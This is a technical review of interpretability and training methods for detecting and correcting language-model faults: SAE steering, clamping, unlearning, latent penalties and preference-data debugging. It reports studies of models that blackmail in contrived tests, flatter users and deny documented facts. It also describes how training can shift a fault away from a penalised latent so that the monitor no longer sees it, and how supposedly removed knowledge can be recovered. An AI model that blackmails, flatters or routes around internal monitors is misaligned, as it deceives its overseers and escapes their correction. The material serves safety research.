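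$$w \cdot x = (W_{\mathrm{dec}}^{\top} w) \cdot z + w \cdot b_{\mathrm{pre}} + w \cdot \varepsilon$$

The first term is a weighted sum of latent strengths, which an SAE probe could also compute, and the second is a constant. The last term depends on the remainder, which the SAE probe never receives, so only the ordinary probe can use any evidence of harmful intent that lies there. However, an SAE probe can learn some patterns that a linear probe on raw activations can't, because the encoder isn't linear. It also has many more weights to fit, which is a disadvantage when labelled examples are scarce.

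Defenders of SAEs reply that their best use has always been suggesting concepts nobody was looking for, rather than detecting known ones. A probe can't do this because it needs labelled examples of a property someone has already thought of. This limited claim seems right. If OpenAI had collected labelled examples of sycophancy before the GPT-4o update, it could have tested the update for sycophancy without any interpretability tool. The copyright latent that Jiralerspong and Bricken found in GPT-OSS-20B shows that a dictionary can reveal a difference its users did not expect.

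But for discovery, dictionaries should be compared with scaffolded prompting and comparisons of answers, rather than with probes. Those simpler methods did as well or better on AuditBench and in Kempf and colleagues' tests. The case for dictionaries therefore depends mainly on faults that answers to the available prompts do not reveal, such as Gemma's assumption about its user, and few blind tests have used such faults.

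A developer searching for an unknown fault would do well to start by trying varied conversations and comparing the answers. They can then examine the model's internals if this finds nothing or reveals a change that needs explaining. The tools compare as follows.

| Tool | Access needed | Cost | What it finds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scaffolded prompting | Prompting, with control over the chat format | Many sampled answers; no training | Faults that some prompt can bring out |
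| Language model that compares answers | Answers from both models | About 1,000 answers per model, plus the reading | Broad changes in content, tone and length |
| SAE on a separate reader model | Answers from both models; a reader with a dictionary | The same answers, plus a pass through the reader | Changes in wording, symbols and formatting |
| Semantic search of training data | The training data | Indexing and searching the data | Training examples that could explain a suspicion |
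| Average activation difference | Weights of both versions | 10,000 texts through each version; no training | The subject of narrow fine-tuning |
| Neuron comparison | Weights of both versions | No training, but neurons need descriptions | Neurons behind behaviours planted by fine-tuning |
| SAE on the suspect model | Its activations and a dictionary; the earlier version for diffing | Low with a public dictionary; otherwise a training run | Candidate concepts, among many irrelevant ones |
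| Crosscoder | Activations from both models | A new dictionary for each pair of models | Candidate differences, even between architectures |
| Probe | Activations and labelled examples | Very low | Only the property in the labels |

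## Correcting behaviour while the model runs

Once a developer knows which latent produces a fault, the quickest correction is to edit the activations every time the model runs. The weights stay the same, and the developer can switch the edit off at any time. Steering and ablation are then part of the running system instead of one-off tests, so their side effects and the computation they add matter much more.

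### The interventions and what they need

The simplest edit is steering, $h' = h + \alpha d$. It can subtract a harmful feature or strengthen a safety feature that training has weakened, such as the GPT-4o latent that is most active at the start of assistant messages. The serving system needs only one stored vector and one addition per token. Since the vector never changes, a developer could build it into the layer's output as a fixed offset.

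A fixed edit ignores how active the latent is. Suppose its strength is 3 on one token and 0 on the next. Subtracting 3 removes the feature from the first token but pushes the second below its normal level. Mean ablation adapts to each token:

$$h' = h - \big((h - \bar{a}) \cdot d\big)\, d$$

Here $\bar{a}$ is the average activation, and setting $\bar{a}$ to zero removes the component entirely. This also needs no dictionary at run time, but it can affect related concepts. If the direction for French text is (1, 0) and the one for French recipes is (0.6, 0.8), a French sentence unrelated to recipes might have the activation (5, 0). Removing the recipe direction would still change it to (3.2, −2.4).

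Clamping edits the latent itself. In the version that Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, use, the encoder computes all the strengths $z$, the system replaces $z_i$ with a chosen value $c$, and the decoder rebuilds the activation. The system then adds back the part of the original activation that the dictionary failed to reconstruct, $e = h - \hat{x}(z)$. Everything except the edited latent cancels out:

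$$h' = \hat{x}(z') + e = h + (c - z_i)\, d_i$$

Clamping a latent to zero only affects tokens where the latent is active. Clamping it to another value can raise or lower its strength. For example, clamping to 2 lowers a strength of 3 and raises a strength of 0.

Clamping a latent requires computing its current strength, and the amount of computation and memory this takes depends on the dictionary's activation function. With ReLU or JumpReLU, the system needs only that latent's encoder weights, which are 4,096 numbers for Llama 3.1 8B. With TopK, it has to score every latent to determine whether this one is among the $k$ strongest. For 131,072 latents, that means keeping about 1.1 gigabytes of encoder weights in memory at two bytes per weight.

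The most selective approach edits the activation only when a detector fires:

$$h' = h + g(x)\,(c - z_i)\, d_i$$

where $g(x)$ is 1 if the detector's score for the text $x$ exceeds a threshold and 0 otherwise. Muhamed, Bonato and colleagues (2025), in *SAEs Can Improve Unlearning*, use the share of tokens on which at least one of a chosen set of latents is active as the score. They usually set the threshold at the 95th percentile for ordinary text, so about 5% of such text will trigger the edit by mistake. The serving system has to run the encoder on every request, including harmless ones, and score the prompt before deciding whether to edit it.

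Li, Duan and colleagues (2026), in *Test-Time Unlearning via Sparse Autoencoder*, found that memory use and response time with a detector running were nearly the same as for the unmodified model. Their custom GPU program runs the encoder and the detector while the model generates text, and updates the detector's statistics without storing earlier activations. They tested only two models, with 1 billion and 1.5 billion parameters, so the result is weak evidence about large commercial services.

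All of these methods require access to the model's intermediate activations, so a company that uses someone else's model through an ordinary text interface cannot apply them.

### The cost of running on a reconstruction

If the system passes on the reconstruction without adding back $e$, the later layers lose whatever the dictionary missed, even when nobody has edited a latent. In *Low-Rank Adapting Models for Sparse Autoencoders*, Chen, Engels and Tegmark (2025) measured this loss by inserting one dictionary into each of three Gemma 2 models and testing the models on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many academic subjects.

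| | Original model | With SAE | With SAE, after adapting the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 49.3% | 44.2% | 45.8% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 70.0% | 64.2% | 65.7% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 72.1% | 70.9% | 71.3% |

The last column shows their remedy, which adapts the model to the dictionary. They freeze the dictionary and the model's original weights, then train small additions to those weights, using low-rank adaptation (LoRA), to bring the model's predictions with the dictionary inserted closer to the original ones. Training on 15 million tokens closed 30% to 55% of the gap in prediction loss but recovered less of the lost MMLU accuracy. Adapting only the first layer after the dictionary achieved 88% of the improvement from adapting all the layers after the dictionary.

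The errors compound when several layers run on reconstructions. In Llama 3.1 8B, the prediction loss was 2.60 with one dictionary, 3.55 with three and 7.83 with seven. Adapting the model reduced the loss with seven dictionaries to 2.78.

For correcting a fault, it is simpler to avoid reconstruction loss than to adapt the model to it. Adding a direction to the original activation causes no such loss, and neither does clamping with the error term, although the error term also preserves any part of the fault that the dictionary missed. Adapting the model makes more sense for research that needs the model to run entirely on latents, but the adapted model differs slightly from the original.

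### What steering costs in general ability

Edits can do a lot of damage even without reconstruction loss. *Steering Language Model Refusal with Sparse Autoencoders* (O'Brien, Majercak and colleagues, 2024) describes an attempt to make Microsoft's Phi-3 Mini refuse harmful requests more often. The researchers found fewer than 100 latents that were active on at least two tokens when the model refused to write a manual for making a Molotov cocktail. They clamped candidates to a high value and chose the one that most consistently increased refusals. They then held it at 10 or 12 throughout every conversation, adding back the error term to avoid reconstruction loss.

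Both kinds of request in the results table come from the Wild Guard benchmark, and GSM8K tests school mathematics. Attention steering increases the model's attention to a system prompt about safety.

| | Harmful requests refused | Harmless requests refused | MMLU | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No change | 58.3% | 6.0% | 68.8% | 82.5% |
| System prompt | 69.5% | 18.1% | 68.0% | 83.5% |
| Attention steering | 91.6% | 56.4% | 56.3% | 69.1% |
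| Latent clamped to 10 | 90.7% | 40.6% | 58.6% | 70.0% |
| Latent clamped to 12 | 96.0% | 68.4% | 36.0% | 35.6% |

The steered model scored lower on the tests because it got more questions wrong. The researchers found no refusals in its answers, but on MMLU it chose option C far too often. Strengthening a latent unrelated to refusal, one for Western philosophy, could lower the scores even more, and it led the model to claim that Alan Turing had created the Teenage Mutant Ninja Turtles. In Llama 3.1 8B, clamping a refusal latent raised refusals of harmful requests from 60% to 80% and lowered MMLU from 68% to 59%.

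O'Brien and colleagues don't know why this happens. Their dictionary had only 24,576 latents, and a larger one might have had a more precise latent for refusal. But attention steering, which uses no dictionary, did similar damage, so strong interventions inside a model may be risky in general.

Newer work asks whether developers can predict the side effects. Duan (2026), in *Pre-Intervention Prediction of Sparse Autoencoder Steering Side Effects*, steered with 300 latents in each of four models, the largest of which was Llama 3.1 8B. For a small edit, the change in the strength $u_j$ of another latent in a later layer is approximately

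$$\Delta u_j \approx \alpha\, \nabla_h u_j \cdot d$$

An edit should therefore spread widely if its direction overlaps with many directions that later latents respond to. Duan predicted side effects from easily computed statistics, such as how crowded the space around a latent's direction is, then tested the predictions on held-out latents. In Llama, the latents predicted to steer cleanly disturbed fewer other latents for the same effect on the output, but their effects were no more consistent across texts. In Pythia-70M, the benefit was mainly greater consistency. The most useful statistic also differed between models. These predictions could help a developer decide which latents to try first, but they don't replace tests like MMLU, which Duan did not run.

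A detector is a more direct way to limit the damage. Muhamed and colleagues tried to remove knowledge about biological weapons from Gemma 2 2B by clamping the same latents with and without a detector. Strong clamping without the detector removed the knowledge but also lowered MMLU accuracy. With the detector, the model kept more than 99% of its MMLU accuracy and lost at least as much hazardous knowledge. A detector would help less with a fault like GPT-4o's sycophancy, which could appear in almost any conversation, because the detector would have to fire much of the time.

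### Steering compared with prompting and fine-tuning

A run-time edit is worth considering only if easier methods don't work as well. Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025), in *AxBench*, compared methods for making Gemma 2 models bring a given concept into their answers. They sampled 500 concepts for each layer they tested, taking them from the automatic labels of Gemma Scope latents. A language model scored each answer from 0 to 2 for the presence of the concept, relevance to the user's instruction and fluency. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three:

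$$S = \frac{3}{1/s_{\text{concept}} + 1/s_{\text{instruction}} + 1/s_{\text{fluency}}}$$

If any of the three is zero, the overall score is zero too, so a fluent answer that ignores the concept gets nothing.

For prompting, a language model wrote an instruction to include the concept. Fine-tuning methods such as LoRA used 72 training examples that included it. The simplest steering vector, the difference in means, is the average activation on examples with the concept minus the average on examples without it. Wu and colleagues introduced ReFT-r1, which trains a single direction both to detect the concept and to produce it.

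SAEs did badly, and two replies attributed this to the choice of latents. Arad and colleagues applied their filter, which drops latents with little effect on the output. The table gives scores for the two layers tested in Gemma 2 9B, with Arad and colleagues' results in the last two rows.

| | Layer 20 | Layer 31 |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 1.075 | 1.072 |
| LoRA | 0.602 | 0.580 |
| ReFT-r1 | 0.630 | 0.401 |
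| Difference in means | 0.322 | 0.158 |
| SAE, original test | 0.191 | 0.140 |
| SAE, new test, all latents | 0.293 | 0.387 |
| SAE, new test, best filter | 0.546 | 0.470 |

Better selection explains only part of the improvement. At layer 31, the score rose from 0.140 to 0.387 before any filtering, so most of the gain must come from other differences in how the two teams steered. The filter also drops concepts whose latents steer badly, while the scores for the other methods include the difficult concepts.

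Jørgensen and Hansen replaced the automatic labels with tags that users had given to posts on Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer sites. They matched latents to these tags and tuned the steering strength separately for each latent. On several sites, steering Gemma 2 9B then scored about as well as LoRA had in the original test. Prompting still did better, and its scores also rose with the new labels, perhaps because the tags are simpler concepts. The method keeps only the 50 best matches from each site, so these concepts are probably easier to steer than a random sample.

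Researchers still do not agree on how to choose latents. Jørgensen and Hansen found that a filter like Arad and colleagues' made only a modest difference. *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (2026) reports that taking the latents with the highest statistical scores is not the best approach. It suggests including latents that point in similar directions, to account for feature splitting.

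These comparisons measure how well a method adds a topic, such as baseball, to an answer. Suppressing a fault is a different task, and a model may not follow an instruction to stop doing something. But prompting did much better than the other methods on the 9B model in both the original test and the replies, and prompting needs no access to the model's internals. OpenAI also tried a new system prompt first when GPT-4o became sycophantic.

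### Removing hazardous knowledge

Some researchers use run-time edits instead of training to remove knowledge from a model, which is called unlearning. The usual test for hazardous knowledge is WMDP, a set of 3,668 multiple-choice questions on biological, chemical and cyber weapons. The questions are a proxy for more dangerous knowledge. *The WMDP Benchmark* (2024) reports that two models scored about as well on the biology questions as on 122 more sensitive, private ones, both before and after unlearning.

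Early SAE methods selected latents that were often active on hazardous biology texts but rarely on harmless ones, and clamped them to a negative value whenever they were active. According to *Don't Forget It! Conditional Sparse Autoencoder Clamping Works for Unlearning* (2025), this did worse than RMU, a method that changes the model's weights. Muhamed and colleagues outperformed RMU by adding their detector. They tested Gemma 2 2B on 522 biology questions that it originally answered correctly however the options were ordered. Their method reduced its accuracy from 100% to 29.6%, close to the 25% expected from guessing, while RMU reduced it to 50.0%.

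Li and colleagues report an even lower figure for cybersecurity questions, where accuracy fell from about 32% to zero in both of their models. The score is zero because the system replaces the answer with "I don't know" whenever the detector fires. A model that had forgotten the subject would still guess right about a quarter of the time, because the questions have four options. The original models did little better than that, so they had little knowledge to remove.

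The detector had also learned to respond to confident openings such as "The correct answer is", which are unrelated to cybersecurity but were common in the hazardous training examples. Li and colleagues found a latent for these openings when they traced some of the detector's false alarms.

All of these run-time methods leave the knowledge in the weights, so anyone who has the weights can run the model without the edit. Muhamed and colleagues acknowledge that their method does not guarantee complete removal. Changing the weights doesn't guarantee it either, so researchers test whether the knowledge is gone or only hidden.

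One way to test whether a model has lost knowledge is to train it further and see what returns. If training on some of the forgotten facts also restores others that were not in the new data, the model had never lost them. *Erase or Hide?* (2025) uses this reasoning to argue that existing unlearning methods often teach a model to suppress knowledge. *Rethinking Benign Relearning* (2026) reports that training on even harmless text can restore some of what a model seemed to have forgotten. *BLUR* (2025) tested three unlearning methods this way, and further training increased the overlap between the model's output and the forgotten answers every time, even when the text had little to do with the subject.

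Another test uses an SAE to restore the missing features directly. Jang, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Suppression or Deletion*, applied it to image classifiers that 12 methods had made unable to recognise one class, such as birds. They found the latents specific to that class and pushed them back towards their values in the original model:

$$z_j' = z_j^{\text{unlearned}} + \alpha\,\big(z_j^{\text{original}} - z_j^{\text{unlearned}}\big)$$

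Accuracy on birds rose from zero to nearly 100% with several methods, which suggests that those methods had only hidden the class. Accuracy stayed at zero with a method that resets whole layers.

However, the test may overstate how much knowledge remains. An $\alpha$ of 1 would restore the original values, but Jang and colleagues used 10, which goes far beyond them. An edit that strong might supply the answer instead of recovering knowledge that remained in the model. They also got high accuracy from a classifier retrained without any bird pictures. They attribute this to what it had learned in pretraining, but a classifier never trained on bird pictures, even in pretraining, would be a better control. They did not test language models.

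A more practical test is to attack the complete system and see whether a user can get around the edit. Li and colleagues sampled up to 64 answers per question, reworded the prompts and trained the models further, and accuracy never rose above 0.25%. Muhamed and colleagues let a simulated attacker fine-tune Gemma on the biology questions themselves. When the detector was added only after the fine-tuning, accuracy rose gradually as training continued. Both tests assume that the attacker cannot switch off the edit, which is realistic for a model behind a company's interface but not for one whose weights are public.

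### When a run-time correction makes sense

An edit of this kind makes most sense as a stopgap. A developer who finds a serious fault after release may need days or weeks to retrain the model, but can apply a steering vector sooner. A new system prompt or a return to the previous version is usually simpler, so steering is mainly useful when there is no good earlier version and instructions don't stop the fault. Before using steering, the developer should measure refusals of harmless requests and scores on general tests, since the Phi-3 results show how much a seemingly successful edit can break.

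Runtime correction suits narrow faults better than broad ones. If a fault appears only in recognisable situations, such as requests about one dangerous subject, a detector can turn the correction on then and leave most conversations unchanged. A broad fault needs an edit that is almost always on, and it may depend on several latents, as emergent misalignment seems to in some models.

Run-time edits are a poor choice when the weights are public, when someone needs proof that knowledge has been removed, or when the model must keep its full ability in mathematics or other demanding work. Jørgensen and Hansen describe steering as "*controlled* damage" that makes a model less useful in production. They see more value in it for research, where it can confirm what a latent does. A developer can also use it to check a diagnosis before retraining the model.

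These studies tested open models outside any commercial service. None documents a company using an SAE latent to correct a live product, although a company could do so without announcing it. O'Brien and colleagues concluded in 2024 that researchers needed to understand and reduce the loss of ability before anyone could use the technique in practice.

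## Correcting behaviour through training and data

A lasting fix has to change the model's weights. A developer can train the faulty model further, or go back to the version before the fault and repeat the training with a direction blocked, a penalty added or the data changed.

### Retraining on good examples

Emergent misalignment is surprisingly easy to reverse. Wang and colleagues took a version of GPT-4o that had become misaligned after training on insecure code, and fine-tuned two copies of it on correct answers. One copy received secure code, and the other received good health advice, which had nothing to do with the original fault. After 35 steps of four examples each, about 140 in total, the first copy gave misaligned answers 0.1% of the time and the second 0.5%. (The paper gives the number of examples as 120 in one place and 200 in another.)

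The repair was less complete on a broader set of tests. All the misaligned behaviours declined, but some had not returned to their original levels after 180 steps. The copy trained on health advice also remained more likely to write insecure code than the other copy. Wang and colleagues suggest that examples from another field mainly stop the fault from spreading, while examples from the same field do more to undo the training that caused it. A developer who knows which data caused a fault should therefore probably start with corrected versions of that data.

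This fix doesn't need an SAE, but the SAE helped to explain that the fault came from strengthening a malicious character the model already had. That may be why so few examples could reverse it. A developer can also use the SAE to check whether the toxic persona latent has fallen back after the fix. The latent rose before any misaligned answers appeared, so it might stay high after they have gone. Wang and colleagues caution that light fine-tuning may not work on other kinds of misalignment. Harmless data can even make a model worse, as it did with the version of GPT-4o that had no safety training.

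### Blocking a direction during training

Sometimes a developer wants to keep the training data but prevent one of its effects. Helena Casademunt and colleagues proposed concept ablation fine-tuning for this purpose in 2025. Bhalla, Loeffler and colleagues (2026), in *Anatomy of Post-Training*, describe it as ablating a concept's representation during training, and Vetter and colleagues list it among the proposed defences against emergent misalignment. With an SAE, the procedure is roughly this:

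1. Find the latents that the training strengthens, for example by comparing the original model with a version trained in the ordinary way.
2. Pick out the latents that represent the unwanted concept and leave those that the task needs.
3. Go back to the original model and train it on the same data, removing the chosen directions from the activations on every pass.
4. Run the finished model without the removal.

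For one direction $d$ of length one, the edit is $h' = h - (h \cdot d)\,d$. If $g$ is the gradient of the loss with respect to $h'$, the gradient that reaches the earlier layers is

$$g - (g \cdot d)\,d$$

which has no component along $d$. For example, if $d$ is (1, 0) and $g$ is (−3, 2), the earlier layers receive (0, 2). They get no signal to write more of the concept along $d$, even if doing so would have lowered the loss. The later layers never see a component along $d$ during training, so they cannot learn to rely on it there either.

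The result depends on choosing the right latents. If a latent's direction has a cosine similarity of 0.8 with the direction the model uses for a concept, removing the latent's direction leaves 60% of the length of the model's direction, and training can strengthen the concept through the remainder. Feature splitting makes such incomplete removal more likely. Removing too much can also interfere with learning. For example, a model trained on code with its computer security latents blocked may fail to learn the task.

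Bhalla and colleagues, most of them at Goodfire, tested a related method that adds the unwanted direction during training instead of removing it. For example, if steering already makes the model cheerful, the model doesn't need to learn cheerfulness to match cheerful examples, and the cheerfulness should disappear when the steering stops. They planted five traits in Llama 3.1 8B by altering the training data for 5% of prompts. One trait was mentioning goblins, which the model then did in about half of its answers to a set of test questions. Steering during training substantially reduced the planted traits, as did inoculation prompting, which achieves the same effect with a temporary instruction to show the trait. The steering directions came from simple differences in means, so this test provides little evidence about whether SAE latents would work as well.

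### Penalising a latent

Another option is to penalise the model during training whenever an unwanted latent is too active. *SASFT* (Deng, Wan and colleagues, 2025) used this penalty to discourage multilingual models from inserting text in a language nobody asked for, such as Chinese characters in a Thai answer. According to *Qwen-Scope*, ordinary fine-tuning does not correct this well because it rewards the model for matching the target response but gives no explicit signal against switching languages.

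To find latents specific to Chinese, the researchers took each latent's average activation on Chinese text, subtracted its average on other languages, and kept the latents with the largest difference. In answers that switched to Chinese, the main Chinese latent's activation began to rise before the first Chinese token. Subtracting that latent's direction just before the switch reduced switching, while subtracting an English latent's direction had little effect. But the subtraction had to be large to work well, and the researchers expected that large edits, or edits to several layers, would damage other abilities, so they moved the correction into training.

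Their penalty uses a latent's pre-activation $f_s(x)$, its value before the encoder sets negative results to zero. For text in language $j$, it is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{reduce}} = \mathbb{E}_x\Big[\sum_{s \in S} \mathrm{ReLU}\big(f_s(x) - \alpha_j\big)\Big], \qquad \mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{text}} + \lambda\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{reduce}}$$

where $S$ is the set of latents for the unwanted language, $\alpha_j$ is their usual pre-activation on text in language $j$, and $\mathcal{L}_{\text{text}}$ is the ordinary fine-tuning loss. Text that is supposed to be in the unwanted language is exempt. Suppose that a Chinese latent averages −1.2 on Thai text and reaches −0.3 on one token. The penalty is then 0.9, although the latent is still officially inactive. A threshold of zero would have missed this rise, and in most of the researchers' tests it worked less well.

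Deng and colleagues fine-tuned five base models on up to 210,000 examples. They compared the penalty with ordinary fine-tuning, additional reinforcement learning that rewarded staying in one language, and a penalty on the probability of tokens from the unwanted language. The table gives the percentage of answers that contained the unwanted language in four of the 30 comparisons.

| Model and unwanted language | Ordinary fine-tuning | Language reward | Token penalty | Latent penalty |
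|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B, Korean | 3.45 | 3.44 | 1.18 | 0.73 |
| Gemma 2 9B, Chinese | 0.78 | 0.78 | 0.96 | 0.41 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, Korean | 0.57 | 0.37 | 0.54 | 0.46 |
| Qwen3 1.7B, Korean | 0.36 | 0.34 | 0.06 | 0.00 |

The latent penalty cut switching by more than half in 23 of the 30 comparisons and gave the lowest switching rate in 28. Applying it to several layers at once worked better than applying it to one. After training against switching to Chinese, side effects were small in tests of knowledge, coding, translation and reasoning. No score was more than 2.9 points below that of ordinary fine-tuning, and some were higher.

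Language is an unusually convenient target because its latents are easy to find and a developer can tell from the text when Chinese is appropriate. Penalising flattery in the same way would require distinguishing empty praise from deserved praise, but the same latent might be active on both.

### How a model can get around an internal signal

Penalising a latent during training can lower its activity without removing the fault it detects. Suppose a model represents flattery along the direction (0.8, 0.6), and the penalty applies to activity along (1, 0). Training can lower the penalty by making the model flatter less. It can also move the representation to (0, 1) and adjust the later layers to read it there. This second change brings the penalty to zero, but the model flatters users as much as before and the latent no longer detects it.

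Bhalla and colleagues saw something like this when they tried to restore refusals that preference training had weakened. They steered the model's activations on the preferred responses during training, and the original refusal direction had less effect on the finished model than before. A new direction computed from the finished model was also weaker than normal, though the loss was smaller. They think the preference data pushed the model to refuse less while the steering pushed it to refuse more, so training encouraged the model to work around the steering.

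Steering towards refusal on the rejected responses, many of which were refusals of harmful requests, worked better. Because the steering accounted for those refusals, training put less pressure on the model to refuse less, and the refusal direction remained usable. The result shows that training can damage the direction a developer is using, but it covers only one behaviour, and the weaker direction doesn't prove that refusal moved elsewhere in the model.

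Deng and colleagues' results are more reassuring, because they measured language switching by looking for foreign characters in the answers, independently of the latents they penalised. If training had only stopped the SAE from detecting the foreign language, the characters would still have appeared. Faults like deception can't be checked so simply from the output, so the same failure would be harder to notice.

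One precaution is to compute the score with a frozen copy of the original model on fixed text, so that the model in training cannot lower it by changing its own activations. The score can still be inaccurate, so training may teach the model to avoid text that scores high but does not have the fault.

### Predicting what preference data will teach

The fixes described so far do not change the training examples. Bhalla and colleagues also developed a way to examine the data before training, presented with several case studies in Goodfire's *Predictive Data Debugging* (2026). Their main test used Dolci, an open dataset of about 260,000 preference pairs for the Olmo 3 models. Each pair has a preferred and a rejected response to the same prompt. Training on such pairs with direct preference optimisation (DPO) makes the preferred responses more likely relative to the rejected ones.

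The representation is a set of clusters of SAE latents. For the main experiments, the researchers trained the SAE on layer 24 of a version of Llama 3.1 8B that had been through Dolci's supervised fine-tuning (SFT) but not yet DPO. To counter feature splitting, they grouped latents that tend to be active together. For each pair $i$ and latent $g$, they recorded $b_{i,g} = 1$ if the latent was active on only the preferred response, −1 if it was active on only the rejected one, and 0 otherwise. The score for a latent cluster $R$ is the average:

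$$u_i = \frac{1}{|R|}\sum_{g \in R} b_{i,g}$$

If a cluster has four refusal latents, and three are active on only the rejected response while the fourth is inactive on both, the score is −0.75. The researchers then sorted the pairs into groups by the concepts in their responses and compared each group $B$ with the rest of the dataset:

$$\Delta = \mathbb{E}_{i \in B}[u_i] - \mathbb{E}_{i \notin B}[u_i]$$

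If the average refusal score is −0.40 among pairs about crime fiction and −0.05 among the other pairs, $\Delta$ is −0.35, which suggests that training on the data makes the model less likely to refuse requests framed as fiction. Subtracting the average for the other pairs matters because preferred responses may activate more latents just by being longer.

To test the predictions, the researchers trained the model with DPO, sampled its answers to Dolci prompts before and after, and compared the actual change in each latent cluster with the predicted change. The predictions explained 90% of the variation between clusters (an R² of 0.9). A second version of the method, which looks for changes tied to particular kinds of prompt, reached an R² of 0.58. Its prompt groups often contained only about 0.1% of the data (about 260 pairs). Both figures measure changes in latents on prompts from the same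 dataset. They don't measure how well the method predicts behaviour that a user would notice.

### Tracing a loss of refusals

One prediction was that DPO would make the model more likely to comply with harmful requests, because in many preference pairs the preferred response complied with such a request and the rejected one refused. The preferred response often complied because the request was presented as part of a story. One prompt, for example, told the model that it was a rogue AI in a world without ethics and had to find a drug dealer. Standard safety tests confirmed the prediction. Ai2, the institute that develops Olmo, reports that preference training also made Olmo less likely to refuse harmful requests, while improving its general ability. Because Ai2 publishes the data, intermediate models and training recipes, the researchers could change one part and compare the result with the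 official model.

DPO had also reduced refusals of harmless requests, which is desirable, so a good fix had to bring back only the useful refusals. Across four Llama and Olmo models with 7 billion to 70 billion parameters, reward shaping was the only method that did so fairly consistently. It replaces the reward $r$ that DPO implicitly learns with

$$r'(x, y) = r(x, y) - \lambda\, s(x, y)$$

where $s$ scores how strongly response $y$ expresses a concept. The subtraction means that the concept itself earns no reward, and reversing the sign strengthens a concept instead. Removing examples can only stop the model from learning what they teach, whereas raising $\lambda$ can push refusals above their original level.

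The SAE is most useful here for discovering that a problem exists. Once a developer can describe the problem, a simpler tool may find the training examples responsible. Goodfire's *Probe-Based Data Attribution* used a probe to investigate a similar loss of refusals in the older OLMo 2 7B. Removing the examples it flagged and retraining cut harmful compliance by 63%, while swapping their preferred and rejected labels instead cut it by 78%. The probe outperformed gradient-based methods and a language model judge and, once trained, cost a tenth as much.

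Bhalla and colleagues tried to reduce one formatting habit at a time, such as bold text, emojis or tables. Linear probes tended to act as general style detectors, so targeting one habit reduced the others too. SAE latents had the advantage of affecting the other habits less, but they also reduced formatting less overall, perhaps because of feature splitting.

Narrower faults were harder to fix. Using the method, the researchers found that DPO taught the model to praise users for nonsensical ideas about physics and to invent links when asked about sensitive topics. They also found a group of requests for fan fiction about characters whose flatulence kills the fish in a pond, which few people would think to test for. The best intervention reduced all the narrow faults on average, but only the drop in invented links was statistically significant, and that drop was partial. Filtering the fan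 fiction out of the preference data didn't stop DPO from encouraging it. The researchers later found a much larger group of such examples in the earlier SFT data.

The correction barely changed general sycophancy either. The model was already highly sycophantic before DPO, and Dolci contained few clearly sycophantic examples outside physics. Strengthening the correction eventually lowered the model's general ability but did not make it less sycophantic than before DPO. The training stage at which a model learns a fault like GPT-4o's sycophancy may therefore matter as much as the method of correction.

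### Why removing examples often fails

Google DeepMind found that most safety-relevant traits in its Gemini models seem to come from the combination of pretraining and SFT. In June 2026, Josh Engels and Neel Nanda reported in Google DeepMind's *Why Do Naive SFT Filters for Safety Properties Fail* that filtering bad examples out of the SFT data, an obvious remedy, often works poorly.

Much SFT data consists of answers written by a stronger model, called the teacher. Engels and Nanda took 10,000 prompts from Olmo's SFT data and trained the pretrained version of Gemini 3 Flash on different teachers' answers to them. The model trained on Gemini 3.1 Pro's answers doubted that the year was 2026 and blackmailed people in a contrived test. Both traits largely disappeared when the training used the original Olmo answers or answers from two other companies' models.

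They then looked for the prompts responsible. For blackmail, they found 540 prompts that led to roleplay. Replacing Gemini's answers to these prompts with Olmo's removed the trait, but deleting the prompts had almost no effect. They got the same results for the date confusion with 734 prompts whose answers mentioned dates.

Conmy (2026), in *Open Distillation of Hereditary Traits*, reproduced the blackmail result with open models. An Nvidia model blackmailed in about 5% of trials before training on answers from Google's Gemma 4 31B, and in 25.8% afterwards. Deleting the 844 roleplay prompts from the set of 20,000 left the rate at 26.2%. Keeping those prompts but replacing their answers with ones from a better-behaved model lowered it to 8.7%.

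Conmy also trained a small Llama model on answers from a Qwen model that repeats Chinese government positions. A filter found only four China-related examples among 20,000. With those removed, the Llama model still denied about 35% of the documented facts it was asked about, compared with about 1% before training. Adding 660 questions about China with honest answers from another model reduced the rate to roughly 5%.

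When examples of a trait are deleted, the model learns how to respond in those cases from the rest of the data. That data may contain milder versions of the trait, or its answers may fit the character of an assistant that has the trait. A replacement answer shows the model what to do instead, which may also be why swapping labels worked better than deletion on OLMo 2. Hidden statistical patterns are a less likely reason for a trait to survive deletion. Anthropic found that subliminal learning, which relies on such patterns, failed when teacher and student had different base models, whereas these traits passed between different models.

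Changing the teacher doesn't fix every behaviour. Changing the prompts reduced Gemini's tendency to express distress when repeatedly told that it is wrong, but which teacher had answered them made little difference. It also wasn't obvious in advance that roleplay was behind the blackmail. An SAE might help by suggesting such related concepts, but neither study used one, so this is untested.

### Tracing a fault to pretraining text

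A developer might instead look for the source of a fault in the pretraining data. Vetter and colleagues ranked one million web documents by how strongly they activated 23 latents that induce misalignment. The pretraining data of the four models they studied is secret, so they substituted documents from Olmo's open corpus. The top documents often concerned villains, domination and abuse. The top documents for latents related to sarcasm shared a mocking tone but little else.

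Fine-tuning a model on a latent's top 1,000 documents raised that latent's activation in 21 of 23 cases. To test whether the documents could also cause misalignment, the researchers turned documents for three latents into question-and-answer pairs, keeping the human author's content and tone. The highest rate of misaligned answers across three models was 4.6%, in a run where 32% of answers were incoherent. When GPT-4o mini used the same documents only as inspiration for new questions and answers, misalignment reached 10.4% in Gemma 3 27B, with 9.6% of answers incoherent. New pairs inspired by random documents produced 4.0% misalignment under the same settings, so the subject matter of the latents' documents contributed.

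A document that strongly activates a harmful latent may therefore do little harm as a training example. Either the question-and-answer format or the style of machine-written text seems to matter, but the experiment can't separate the two. It also doesn't show what would happen if a developer removed such documents before pretraining, since the models had already learned these concepts. It would be premature to remove text about villains based on this ranking alone.

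### Rechecking a repaired model

After repairing a model, the developer should repeat the tests that revealed the fault, using prompts that played no part in choosing the fix. Some of these prompts should be close to the data that caused the problem, because a repair can suppress the general fault and leave the narrow one, as happened when training on health advice was used to repair a model trained on insecure code. The developer should also repeat the tests of general ability and refusals that steering requires.

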